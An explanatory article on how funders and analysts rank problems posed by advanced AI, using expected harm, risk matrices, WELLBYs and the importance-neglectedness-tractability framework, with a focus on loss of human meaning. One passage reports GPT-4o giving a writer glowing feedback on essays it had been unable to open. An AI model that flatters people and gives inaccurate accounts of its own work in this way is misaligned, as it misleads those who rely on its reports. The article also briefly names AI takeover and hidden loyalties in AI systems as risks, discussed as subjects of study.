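# How problems posed by advanced AI are ranked by priority, and where loss of human meaning falls

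## What it means to rank AI problems, and what loss of meaning is

Ranking the problems that advanced AI poses means deciding which should get the next share of money, working time or political attention. The candidates include weapons that AI systems help people build, systems that escape human control, the concentration of power in a few hands, mass unemployment, and the possibility that people lose their sense of purpose once machines do most of what they used to do. Foundations, governments, companies and career advisers all make such rankings. Their rankings differ partly because they disagree about facts and values, and partly because "priority" can mean several things.

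People whom AI has made rich now face this decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price. Suppose one such donor has $100 million to commit this year and three proposals to consider. A biosecurity group wants to stop people from using AI systems to engineer viruses as weapons. A team of auditors wants to test whether the AI systems that governments buy have hidden loyalties to whoever trained them. A third applicant wants to find out what gives people a sense of purpose in towns where AI has taken over most of the skilled work, and to fund more of it. To decide where to send the money, the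 donor needs to know more than which danger is largest.

Donors have already chosen different priorities. According to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn fund research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed a large trial of unconditional cash. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the company, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. The money will go to areas that include disease research, jobs and preparation for biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Ten other foundations have formed Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that the MacArthur Foundation announced. Its areas are democracy, education,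 labour, security, and humanities and culture. Of all the areas these donors fund, humanities and culture is the closest to a concern with purpose, and its stated aim is to enhance creativity and protect the work of artists.

Purpose is a practical concern because of what AI systems could already do by late 2026. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the best models scored slightly above guesswork in mid-2023 on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and that many have outscored human experts since early 2025. Anthropic built a product called Cowork in under two weeks by having its own coding tool write most of the code. In mathematics, AI systems have moved from contest problems to research. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Open Thread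 451*, on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, then carried a job notice for any mathematician who was depressed by the news and wondering what was left for humans to do. The job was AI safety research at an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding, and it was pitched partly as work that nobody can automate. One notice is poor evidence of how mathematicians feel in general, but the worry it describes is about something an existing system has reportedly done.

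### Three questions behind the word "priority"

Risk managers, such as a company's safety team, an insurer or a civil-protection office, want to know which problem is most dangerous. They compare problems by expected harm, which is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. The number of other people working on a problem matters to them only to the extent that this work makes the harm smaller or less likely.

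Governments also have to ask which problem is most urgent, meaning how much they would lose by acting later instead of now. Legislative time is scarce, and some choices are hard to reopen. 80,000 Hours distinguishes how long the world has before very capable systems arrive from how fast those systems change things once they do. For comparison, about fifty years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement. A very large danger can allow some delay if later action would work equally well, but a smaller one may need action now if, for instance, the people who come to control an army of AI systems could afterwards block any rule about who controls it.

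Funders and people choosing careers need to know where one more dollar or one more person would do the most good. 80,000 Hours bases its list of world problems on this question, "given how effort is already allocated in society". The answer depends on the size of a problem (importance), how little effort it already receives (neglectedness) and how far extra work would help (tractability). Priorities also shift as people act on them, and 80,000 Hours concedes that its list would have to look completely different if everyone followed its advice.

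This way of thinking owes much to effective altruism, a loose movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a person's time and money. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, traces the movement from charity evaluation in the late 2000s to its present concern with global catastrophe. It also reports that many in the Trump administration think the movement feeds exaggerated fears about AI. A critic could reject the movement's estimates of danger and still think that donors should ask what an extra dollar achieves.

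Even within AI, the most dangerous problem may not be the one where extra work does the most good. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top, though it was unsure how likely or severe they would be. It reasoned that so few people worked on them that an additional person might do more good there than on the risk of AI systems taking over. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI systems, while only tens work directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. The 2025 update adds that the problem may prove less pressing once more people look into it.

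The three questions are easy to confuse when their answers agree. 80,000 Hours says it ranks AI first because the technology could cause problems as severe as human extinction, because these could come soon, and because few people work on them. These reasons concern danger, urgency and marginal value respectively, and all three favor prioritizing AI as a whole. For the donor with three proposals, the answers may differ. She could consistently believe that engineered viruses are the most dangerous of the three problems, that hidden loyalties are the most urgent because governments are signing contracts now, and that her money would do the most good funding work on human purpose, if hardly anyone else is paying for it.

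Timing also complicates her choice. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), researchers Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might hire AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. If a dollar buys far more research then than it does today, she should save some of her money for that period, even when the problem is grave.

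For someone choosing a career, personal fit can matter more than a problem's rank. 80,000 Hours estimates that a person may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, so a lower-ranked problem can be the right one for them to work on.

### Catastrophic, existential and structural risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of sudden or very large harm, such as mass death or economic collapse. For example, a small group could use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills a hundred million people, after which the world slowly recovers. Studies set their own thresholds for what counts as "catastrophic", so the probabilities reported in two surveys may refer to different levels of harm.

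An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. 80,000 Hours compares two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people but lets civilisation recover, and one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but enormously worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards. This is why people who give weight to future generations rank existential risks so high. The standard AI example is a permanent loss of human control to advanced systems, which would qualify even if nobody died but humans never again decided anything important.

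Structural risk is defined by how harm comes about, whatever its size. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI risks into misuse, where someone means harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, because technologies also change everyone's incentives. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after a first strike. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, states would begin to fear for their ability to retaliate, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without malfunctioning or launching a weapon.

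Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a test in which we imagine one person behaving better. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, it may be enough to call it an accident or misuse. If the level of risk would barely change, the cause is structural. Some events that look like plain accidents also have structural causes. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad when they felt they had to impress a new chief executive.

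A problem can be both structural and existential, because "structural" describes how the harm comes about and "existential" describes the outcome. The usual example is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. 80,000 Hours describes how this could happen even if every AI system did what its user intended. A country that kept humans in its military decisions would lose to one that did not, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' labour might treat them as some oil-rich states treat their citizens now.

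Most of the forms of loss of meaning that people worry about would be structural, because they could happen without an attacker or a malfunction. Whether loss of meaning could also be existential depends on how long it lasted and what "potential" includes. If humanity lived forever in comfort but had nothing worthwhile to do, it would have lost most of its potential on some views of a good future and very little on others.

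### What loss of meaning is

Loss of meaning is a lasting and widespread fall in people's sense that their lives have purpose, matter to others or contain worthwhile achievement. This definition excludes a bad year after a redundancy, which isn't lasting, and a private crisis, which isn't widespread. Any of the three parts can fall without the others. For example, a father whose profession disappears may matter as much as ever to his children but feel that he will never again accomplish anything worthwhile.

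Meaning and happiness don't always go together. Someone nursing a dying parent may be miserable for months and never doubt that the work matters. AI could leave many people in the opposite position, with plenty of entertainment and good reported moods but unable to name anything that depends on them.

Lost income is the harm governments best know how to remedy. In the trial Altman backed, the research lab OpenResearch followed 3,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois for three years, paying roughly a third of them $1,000 a month and the rest $50. Observer reports that those who got $1,000 spent much of it on essentials and had more freedom in decisions about work and housing, but that cash alone did not solve deeper problems such as chronic illness. Because employers still needed workers during the trial, it doesn't show what a monthly payment does for people whose work nobody needs.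 Altman has also suggested giving everyone a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. That would also replace purchasing power, but someone could receive it for life and still lack a sense of purpose.

Autonomy is control over the direction of one's own life, or a people's control over its own society. A novice who enters a strict monastery gives up most of their autonomy but may find more meaning than before. The distinction between autonomy and meaning can change how someone judges a fully automated society of plenty. In the 80,000 Hours guide to ranking, the writer says such a society "doesn't sound like the worst fate to me", but objects that it might stop protecting the humans in it. His concern is the loss of control, whereas a reader who cares mainly about meaning would object to that society even if protection were guaranteed.

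Dependence on AI means being unable to manage a task, or a life, without it. This differs from loss of meaning, since either can happen without the other. City dwellers depend on strangers for nearly all their food and don't find their lives less meaningful because of it. A doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided may still care for patients with the same sense of purpose. A translator who has never used a chatbot can stop finding her work meaningful because her clients use one.

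These harms can all occur together, and often do when someone loses a job. People who rank AI problems still have to separate them. Otherwise, they may count one harm twice, or conclude that a remedy for lost income solves a problem it doesn't affect.

Feeling that one's life is meaningful also differs from its being meaningful. Subjectivists about meaning hold that it consists entirely in a person's own fulfilment or engagement. Objectivists think that a meaningful life must contain things that are worth doing, and that people can be mistaken about whether theirs does. A mathematician might spend ten happy, purposeful years on a theorem, unaware that an AI system proved it during the first. A subjectivist would say that her life has lost no meaning. Many objectivists would say that it has lost some, because the contribution she believed she was making had already been made, though others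 would find enough worth in the understanding she gained. People can also be wrong in believing that what they do lacks meaning, like an exhausted nurse who is convinced that her work is pointless while her patients recover because of it.

AI systems can widen this gap because they can easily supply the feeling. In mid-2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for feedback on her essays, and it praised their "unflinching emotional clarity". According to 80,000 Hours, the model had been unable to open the essays, which Guinzburg found out because she kept asking. Someone who didn't keep asking might feel for years that their work had an appreciative reader. Surveys can measure only people's sense of meaning, which is also what the definition above covers. On an objectivist view, meaning could therefore decline while survey results held steady.

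## Drawing up the list and scoring severity and likelihood

Every ranking starts from a list, and a problem missing from the list gets no score. Dozens of lists of AI risks now exist, and the same word often means different things in different lists. "Privacy" can mean that a chatbot should not repeat personal details from its training data, or that a government should not spy on its citizens. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the lists together in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their public database, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

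### From 1,725 risks to 24

The team began by searching for English-language papers that proposed a framework or taxonomy of AI risks, and found 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts with software that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising papers first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant papers were no longer turning up. They read 91 papers in full and kept 43. By December 2025, other people had recommended 122 more documents, of which the team accepted 31.

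The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from each document, keeping the original wording where they could. They first sorted these risks using a scheme that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022 for language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its six areas included discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. When some risks didn't fit, the team changed the scheme and tried again. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned unsafe or unreliable AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and failures of governance, including races between developers. The final scheme has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

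Of the 1,725 risks, 1,506 fitted under a heading. The others were too vague or did not describe a risk; one entry read only "Governance - Regulation". One person coded each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and put any risk that belonged under several headings under the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists all the subdomains. Loss of meaning is not one of them, but three subdomains include parts of it. The shares in this table come from Slattery and colleagues.

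| Subdomain | What in it bears on meaning | Share of all risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | People feel disempowered, or can no longer shape a fulfilling life | 3% | 34% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | People appreciate human skills less | 2% | 32% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | People withdraw from one another, and social ties weaken | 4% | 33% |

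These fragments correspond loosely to purpose, worthwhile achievement and mattering to others, the three parts of meaning in the definition above. Each subdomain also covers much else. The longer description of "devaluation" deals mostly with copyright, artists' incomes and the sameness of machine-made culture. "Overreliance" includes the case of a person in a mental health crisis who gets destructive advice from a chatbot. A fourth subdomain, on inequality and the quality of employment, has a smaller fragment, since it includes the worry that the jobs left after automation will be more monotonous.

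A mathematician with a permanent post might lose interest in her work because machines prove theorems faster than she can. If she never uses AI and makes all her own decisions, a coder would probably file her case under "devaluation", next to the disputes about copyright, where someone looking for threats to human purpose might never find it.

The search rules partly explain this gap. The team excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and papers about a single category of risk, so even a careful paper on AI and the meaning of life would not have qualified. The subject could enter the database only through general frameworks. But rarity alone doesn't keep a subject off the list, since the welfare of AI systems has its own subdomain although only two of the documents discuss it. Partial mentions of lost meaning were common enough to justify a subdomain too, but the coders placed them under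 other headings, in a scheme that began as a list of risks from language models.

The shares in the table measure how often authors mention a risk, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Slattery and colleagues could not record likelihood or severity, and they call for others to assess both. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposed taxonomy that auditors can use to test systems, notes that equivalent concepts from different frameworks appear in the database as separate entries, so some risks are counted more than once. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the total grew from about 770 categories in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025 because the team added more documents, so the growth does not measure rising danger.

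### How other lists treat meaning

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which gathers scientific evidence for policymakers, sorts risks into only three groups. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises them as malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as misleading information; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the systemic group includes risks to human autonomy.

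Autonomy has a fairly narrow sense there. The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard* quotes the concern that AI use "may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them". Computer Weekly describes the evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. By this standard, people keep their autonomy if they can think clearly and act on what they decide, even if they have nothing worthwhile to decide about. The discussion of labour markets covers jobs and wages, so it would count a translator whose clients have switched to AI as a fall in employment, but her lost sense of purpose fits neither heading well.

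*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause: malicious use, a race between developers or states, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. It puts mass unemployment and dependence on AI under the race, because competition pushes companies to automate. Since the list is organised by cause, no outcome has its own entry, not even human extinction. We can therefore infer little about how much the three authors cared about loss of meaning from its absence.

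Lists of the worst risks also tend to follow earlier lists. Chin (2025) reviewed many of these lists in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and judged their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Chin's own six risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin includes the first three because leading AI companies already test for them. That rule makes it harder to include a risk that nobody tests for, however large it is. Gradual loss of control is the closest of the six to loss of meaning, but it concerns who makes the decisions.

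Another way to build a list is to collect things that have already gone wrong. Two of the documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in December 2025 used reported incidents, one with 499 and the other with 135. The advantage of this method is that everything on the list has happened. But an incident report needs a date and usually a victim, and a slow decline in people's sense of purpose would have no clear date or identifiable victim.

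*Astra* (2026), which proposes a database of AI risks for India, argues that a universal list of risks is often counterproductive when people apply it without regard to local conditions. This is plausible for loss of meaning, since automating office work may threaten people's sense of purpose less where most of them find it in family or religion than in a city where most find it in their jobs. A list that draws only on documents in English could easily miss such differences.

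### How splitting a problem lowers its rank

Splitting a problem into parts and scoring each one separately can lower its rank, even when the list includes every part. Suppose an analyst scores loss of meaning at 9, engineered pandemics at 7, concentration of power at 5 and fraud at 4. Loss of meaning ranks first. If the analyst instead lists it as three problems of equal size, each scores 3 and they tie for last. A foundation that funds the top three problems would then fund no work on meaning, although the problem itself hasn't changed.

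Real lists differ in how finely they divide risks. The MIT scheme puts cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons into a single subdomain, while Chin counts cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as two separate risks. The MIT scheme splits unequal treatment of social groups into two subdomains, one for unfair discrimination and one for systems that work less well for some groups. If someone scored all 24 MIT subdomains, the weapons subdomain would start with an advantage in scale because it combines several threats.

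Scoring the parts separately can also understate the harm. A man who loses either his work or his friends may fall back on the other. If AI weakened both at once, he would probably be worse off than one would expect from the separate scores. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture interactions between risks.

The opposite mistake is to combine unrelated worries until they look important. The three subdomains in the table hold about 9% of all the entries, more than the 7% under AI systems that pursue their own goals. But that total is not evidence about loss of meaning, since many of those entries concern copyright, bad advice or other matters. It is sensible to divide a problem only where the parts need different remedies, and then to score it both whole and in parts. If its rank changes a lot, readers should know that the choice of categories produced much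 of the result.

### Expected harm

Once the list is settled, *Astra* notes, practitioners typically assess how likely each risk is and how much impact it would have. Expected harm combines the two. Written as a formula, it is

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each s is its severity.

Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 1% chance that someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills a million people, and a separate 0.1% chance of one that kills 100 million. The first outcome contributes 10,000 expected deaths and the second contributes 100,000, so an analyst who scored only the more likely outcome would miss more than nine-tenths of the expected deaths.

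The formula works only if the outcomes do not overlap, so it is risky to apply it directly to the 24 MIT subdomains, some of which cause others. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers who rush out unsafe systems, and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers the damage such systems might do. If a rushed release killed a million people, an analyst could count the same deaths under both headings. The comparison also needs a single time period and a single assumption about what governments and companies will do during it.

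Slow harms are also hard to score because they come in degrees. A probability for "loss of meaning" makes sense only if it specifies how far people's sense of purpose would fall, in how many people, and for how long. A slight fall in one country may be quite likely, and a deep fall across the world much less so. To score the problem fairly, analysts need to give probabilities for several sizes of fall and add up the results, as with the pathogen. If they treat it as a single event, they have to choose a threshold, and a low one can make the problem look almost certain.

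General risk standards also consider severity and likelihood, but they don't require the formula. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Chin uses the same definition and adds that people usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might occur, their consequences and their likelihood. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 identifies its risks, analyses them, and compares the results with criteria it has chosen. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Organisations that use it prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources.

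ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A software company whose objectives are to make a profit and obey the law can therefore follow the standard faithfully and never record whether the people its product replaces lose their sense of purpose. A government could include that loss if it first decided that protecting its citizens' sense of purpose was part of its job.

### Risk matrices

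Few organisations have a probability for every outcome, so many use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and managers use the cell's colour or rating to decide how much attention to give the risk.

Grouping scores into bands loses information and can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with cuts at 0.33 and 0.67 separating low, medium and high. A risk that scores 0.35 on both scales is medium on both. A second risk, with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.65, is low on likelihood and medium on severity. The matrix rates the first risk higher, even though its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is about 0.12 and the second's is about 0.21.

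Louis Anthony Cox made this criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He also objected that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. In the grid above, a risk that scores 0.01 on both scales falls in the same bottom cell as one that scores 0.32 on both, though the second has about a thousand times the expected harm.

The errors are worst when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are unlikely. For example, a simpler grid might divide each scale at 0.5, so that a risk is "medium" if it is above 0.5 on one scale and "low" if it is below 0.5 on both. Suppose every risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, with an expected harm of 0.09. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, but its expected harm is 0.14. The grid gets the order wrong for every pair of one medium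 and one low risk, so a manager would choose better between them by tossing a coin. AI risks roughly follow this pattern. Chatbots make mistakes every day, most of them minor, whereas an engineered pandemic would be rare and enormously destructive.

Defenders of the matrix reply that it is quick to fill in and easy to communicate. A hospital's managers can complete one in a single meeting, and a minister can read it in a minute. Filling it in also requires people to state a view on every risk, including those they would prefer not to discuss. For AI, accurate numbers are rarely available as an alternative. Nobody knows whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 0.32 or 0.35, and calculating it to two decimal places may give a guess more authority than it deserves.

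This is a good defence of using a matrix to separate trivial risks from serious ones, but a weaker one of using it to rank the serious ones. In the first example, the two likelihoods are practically the same, but the second risk is almost twice as severe. The matrix hides this difference in severity and draws attention to the tiny difference in likelihood. Anyone with rough numbers for both risks can rank them better by multiplying each risk's severity by its likelihood, which takes no longer than finding the right cell.

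Bands of equal width also work poorly for AI harms, which vary enormously in size. If a severity of 1 means the death of all eight billion people, the lowest third of the scale covers everything up to about 2.6 billion deaths. An assessor can do better by making each band ten times as large as the one before, for both likelihood and severity, and adding the two band numbers to get a rating. A lower-rated risk can then have at most ten times the expected harm of a higher-rated one. This is still a large error, though perhaps no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

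### Putting different harms on one scale

An engineered virus kills people, a fraud costs them money, and a biased system for awarding benefits may violate their rights. A loss of meaning might do none of these. Because these harms come in different units, better arithmetic isn't enough to rank them by expected harm. Someone has to decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another.

Analysts sometimes make this decision without saying so. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated AI risks. The examples of "catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in damage. If the two were meant to be equally severe, one death would be equivalent to $100,000 in damage. The ten areas of harm the experts considered did not include wellbeing or meaning.

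Economists usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying, or how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US government agencies have used figures of roughly this size. At that rate, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $10 trillion, a hundred times the figure in the experts' scale.

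An advantage of this method is that it starts from choices people actually make about their own safety. But people with little money can't pay much to avoid a risk, so the method gives their lives a lower value unless the analyst uses one figure for everybody. It is also designed only for small risks to a few people, where the rest of the world carries on as before. Applied to the death of everyone alive, it gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, and nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The figure leaves out future generations. And because it is a price for avoiding death, it doesn't measure the loss when people live on but feel their lives are pointless.

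The WELLBY was designed to cover harms that lower people's life satisfaction. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If AI lowered the life satisfaction of 100 million people by half a point for ten years, the loss would be 500 million WELLBYs. The death of someone who would have lived another 40 years at a satisfaction of 7 is a loss of 280 WELLBYs. By this measure, the half-point fall would be as bad as about 1.8 million such deaths.

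That comparison assumes that a life scored at 0 is neither better nor worse than no life at all. Some people would put that neutral point higher, say at 2. The same death would then count as a loss of only 5 points a year for 40 years, or 200 WELLBYs, and the half-point fall would equal 2.5 million deaths. Surveys of life satisfaction can't settle where the neutral point lies, because that is a judgement about when a life is worth living.

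Another limitation of WELLBYs is that they measure satisfaction, which can differ from meaning, as it does for someone nursing a dying parent. People may also change how they use the scale. If everyone's sense of purpose fell slowly over thirty years, a person might still answer 7, as his parents did, because he was doing as well as his neighbours. The total also doesn't show how a loss is spread. A loss of half a point each for 100 million people counts the same as a loss of five points each for 10 million, although the second group would be in despair.

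Rights are even harder to score, partly because they are meant to rule out certain exchanges, such as jailing an innocent person because enough other people would gain from it. An analyst could take a price from the damages a court awards for a wrongful arrest, but putting a price on the right makes that exchange acceptable whenever the gain is large enough. WELLBYs can also miss violations of rights. If a government secretly reads its citizens' messages and they never find out, their life satisfaction may not change, and the violation would then score zero.

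One response is to report each risk's deaths, costs, rights violations and lost wellbeing on separate scales. This avoids dubious conversions and is enough to rank two risks when one is worse on every scale. But it does not settle which risk ranks higher when one would kill more people and the other would make more people miserable. Anyone with a fixed budget still has to weigh the two, and may do so less carefully without a written rule.

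An explicit conversion at least shows how much the ranking depends on it. At 280 WELLBYs per death, the 110,000 expected deaths from the invented pathogen above come to about 31 million WELLBYs. If the half-point fall in life satisfaction has a probability of 10%, its expected loss is 50 million, so it ranks above the pathogen. A quarter-point fall with the same probability has an expected loss of 25 million and ranks below the pathogen. But if the neutral point is set at 2, the pathogen's total drops to 22 million, and the quarter-point fall ranks above it.

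## Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The donor with $100 million may accept that a fall in life satisfaction carries more expected harm than an engineered pathogen, and still do more good by funding the biosecurity group. That would be true if the group could use her money to make a pandemic much less likely, while nobody yet knew how to protect people's sense of purpose.

To compare what their money would achieve, many philanthropists use a framework of three factors: importance, neglectedness and tractability. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, devised it, and 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell have used versions of it.

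### Good done per extra dollar

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), a researcher at Oxford University, gave the factors exact definitions in a talk on effective altruism. He began with the good that one extra dollar would do and rewrote it as a product of three fractions:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

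The fractions measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, from left to right. "Share of the problem solved" is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. "Proportional increase in resources" cancels too, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt admits that this is mathematically trivial, but he thinks people can estimate the separate fractions more easily than the whole. Neglectedness, for example, is 1 divided by the resources already going to the problem.

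Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, and 1% more resources would solve 0.05% of it. The value of an extra $1 million then depends on how much people already spend on the problem.

| Current annual spending | Increase from an extra $1 million | Share of the problem solved | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 0.05% | 0.5 units |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.005 units |

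The two problems differ only in how much people already spend on them, so the extra million does a hundred times as much good on the $100 million problem as on the $10 billion one. A large enough difference in importance would reverse this. If solving the $10 billion problem were worth 200,000 units of good, the extra million would do 1 unit there, twice as much as on the $100 million problem.

The calculation assumes that solving each percentage point of the problem does the same amount of good, which is not always true. For example, guarding 99 of the 100 laboratories that hold a dangerous virus may achieve little if a thief can still steal it from the last one.

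### Scores, and a factor of a thousand

Because problems can differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours used to score each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which a two-point difference meant a tenfold difference. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so analysts could add the three scores to get a total. A problem that received $100 million a year scored 6 for neglectedness and one that received $10 billion scored 2, a four-point gap that matches the hundredfold difference in the table.

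80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative scale for tractability with an estimate of how much of a problem doubling the resources would solve. It suggested that doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where progress is slow.

Importance was harder to score because it required weighing different kinds of good against each other. The scoring guide gave a 0.01% reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours called such trade-offs extremely uncertain. It also defined wellbeing broadly enough to include a sense of meaning, so an analyst could have scored loss of meaning without changing the framework.

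According to EA Concepts, an online reference guide to effective altruism, 80,000 Hours used these scores in 2016 to identify its ten most promising areas. AI risk came first and health in the developing world came last. The gap between their scores implied that work on AI was over a thousand times more promising. Readers could take a quiz to see how the results changed under different assumptions.

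AI's thousandfold lead is six points on this scale, or two points on each of the three factors. If the scorers had been one point too generous to AI on all three, the true ratio would have been about thirty. The top-ranked problem is likely to have been overestimated, because overestimating a problem helps to put it at the top. 80,000 Hours now makes this point too, and adds that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve. If each factor could vary a hundredfold independently, problems could differ by a factor of a million, but the real range is probably much narrower.

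In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd describes how he and the other founders of 80,000 Hours moved from global health towards AI. They started in 2009 by observing that money does much more good in poor countries than in rich ones. They then looked for larger and more neglected problems, which led them to factory farming, then to threats to future generations, and in 2016 to AI as their top priority.

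In the 80,000 Hours career guide, Todd guesses that work on AI risk is about 100 times as valuable as work on global health. He bases this on AI risk receiving less than 1% as much investment. If the two problems were equally large and returns were logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solved the same share of a problem, the investment gap alone would make extra work on AI risk about 100 times as effective. He thinks AI risk is larger but less tractable, and he keeps the figure of 100 on the assumption that these differences roughly cancel out.

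Todd also offers a check that leaves out future generations. If 10,000 people together lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, that would be equivalent to saving 80 million people alive today, or 8,000 per worker. He reckons 8,000 is about 20 times as many lives as one person could save by donating to global health throughout a career.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk of one percentage point, which is a guess. If the risk is 10% and the 10,000 people remove only a hundredth of it, they save the equivalent of 8 million lives, or 800 each. Each of them then saves twice as many lives as the donor, rather than 20 times as many. Counting future generations would raise that ratio by an amount that depends on how many future people one expects and how much weight one gives them.

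### How 80,000 Hours makes its list now

80,000 Hours no longer publishes numerical scores. Arden Koehler, then the director of its website, explained to a reader that the calculations behind the scores had not really shaped the staff's views, and that the numbers looked more precise than they were. She surveyed colleagues and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results, and decided how to combine them without a vote or formula. She started from the previous list and acknowledged that her own views could have an outsized influence.

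This procedure can include considerations that a score would leave out, but it makes the ranking harder to criticise. Readers of the old tables could object that a problem deserved a 4 for neglectedness instead of a 6. They can still dispute the general reasoning behind the new list, but they can't see which judgement settled the order. 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys, and it chooses many of its advisers partly because they share its values. When the reader suggested a new scoring model built on the factors that drive the staff's views, Koehler was unsure whether to try one and guessed that it would still give a false impression of precision.

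In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs to its list and merged nuclear weapons into war between great powers. It also removed "meta" problems, such as improving institutional decision-making, because they were hard to rank against the problems they were meant to help solve. The main list became a more unified ranking, and more speculative problems are now in a separate group called "emerging priorities".

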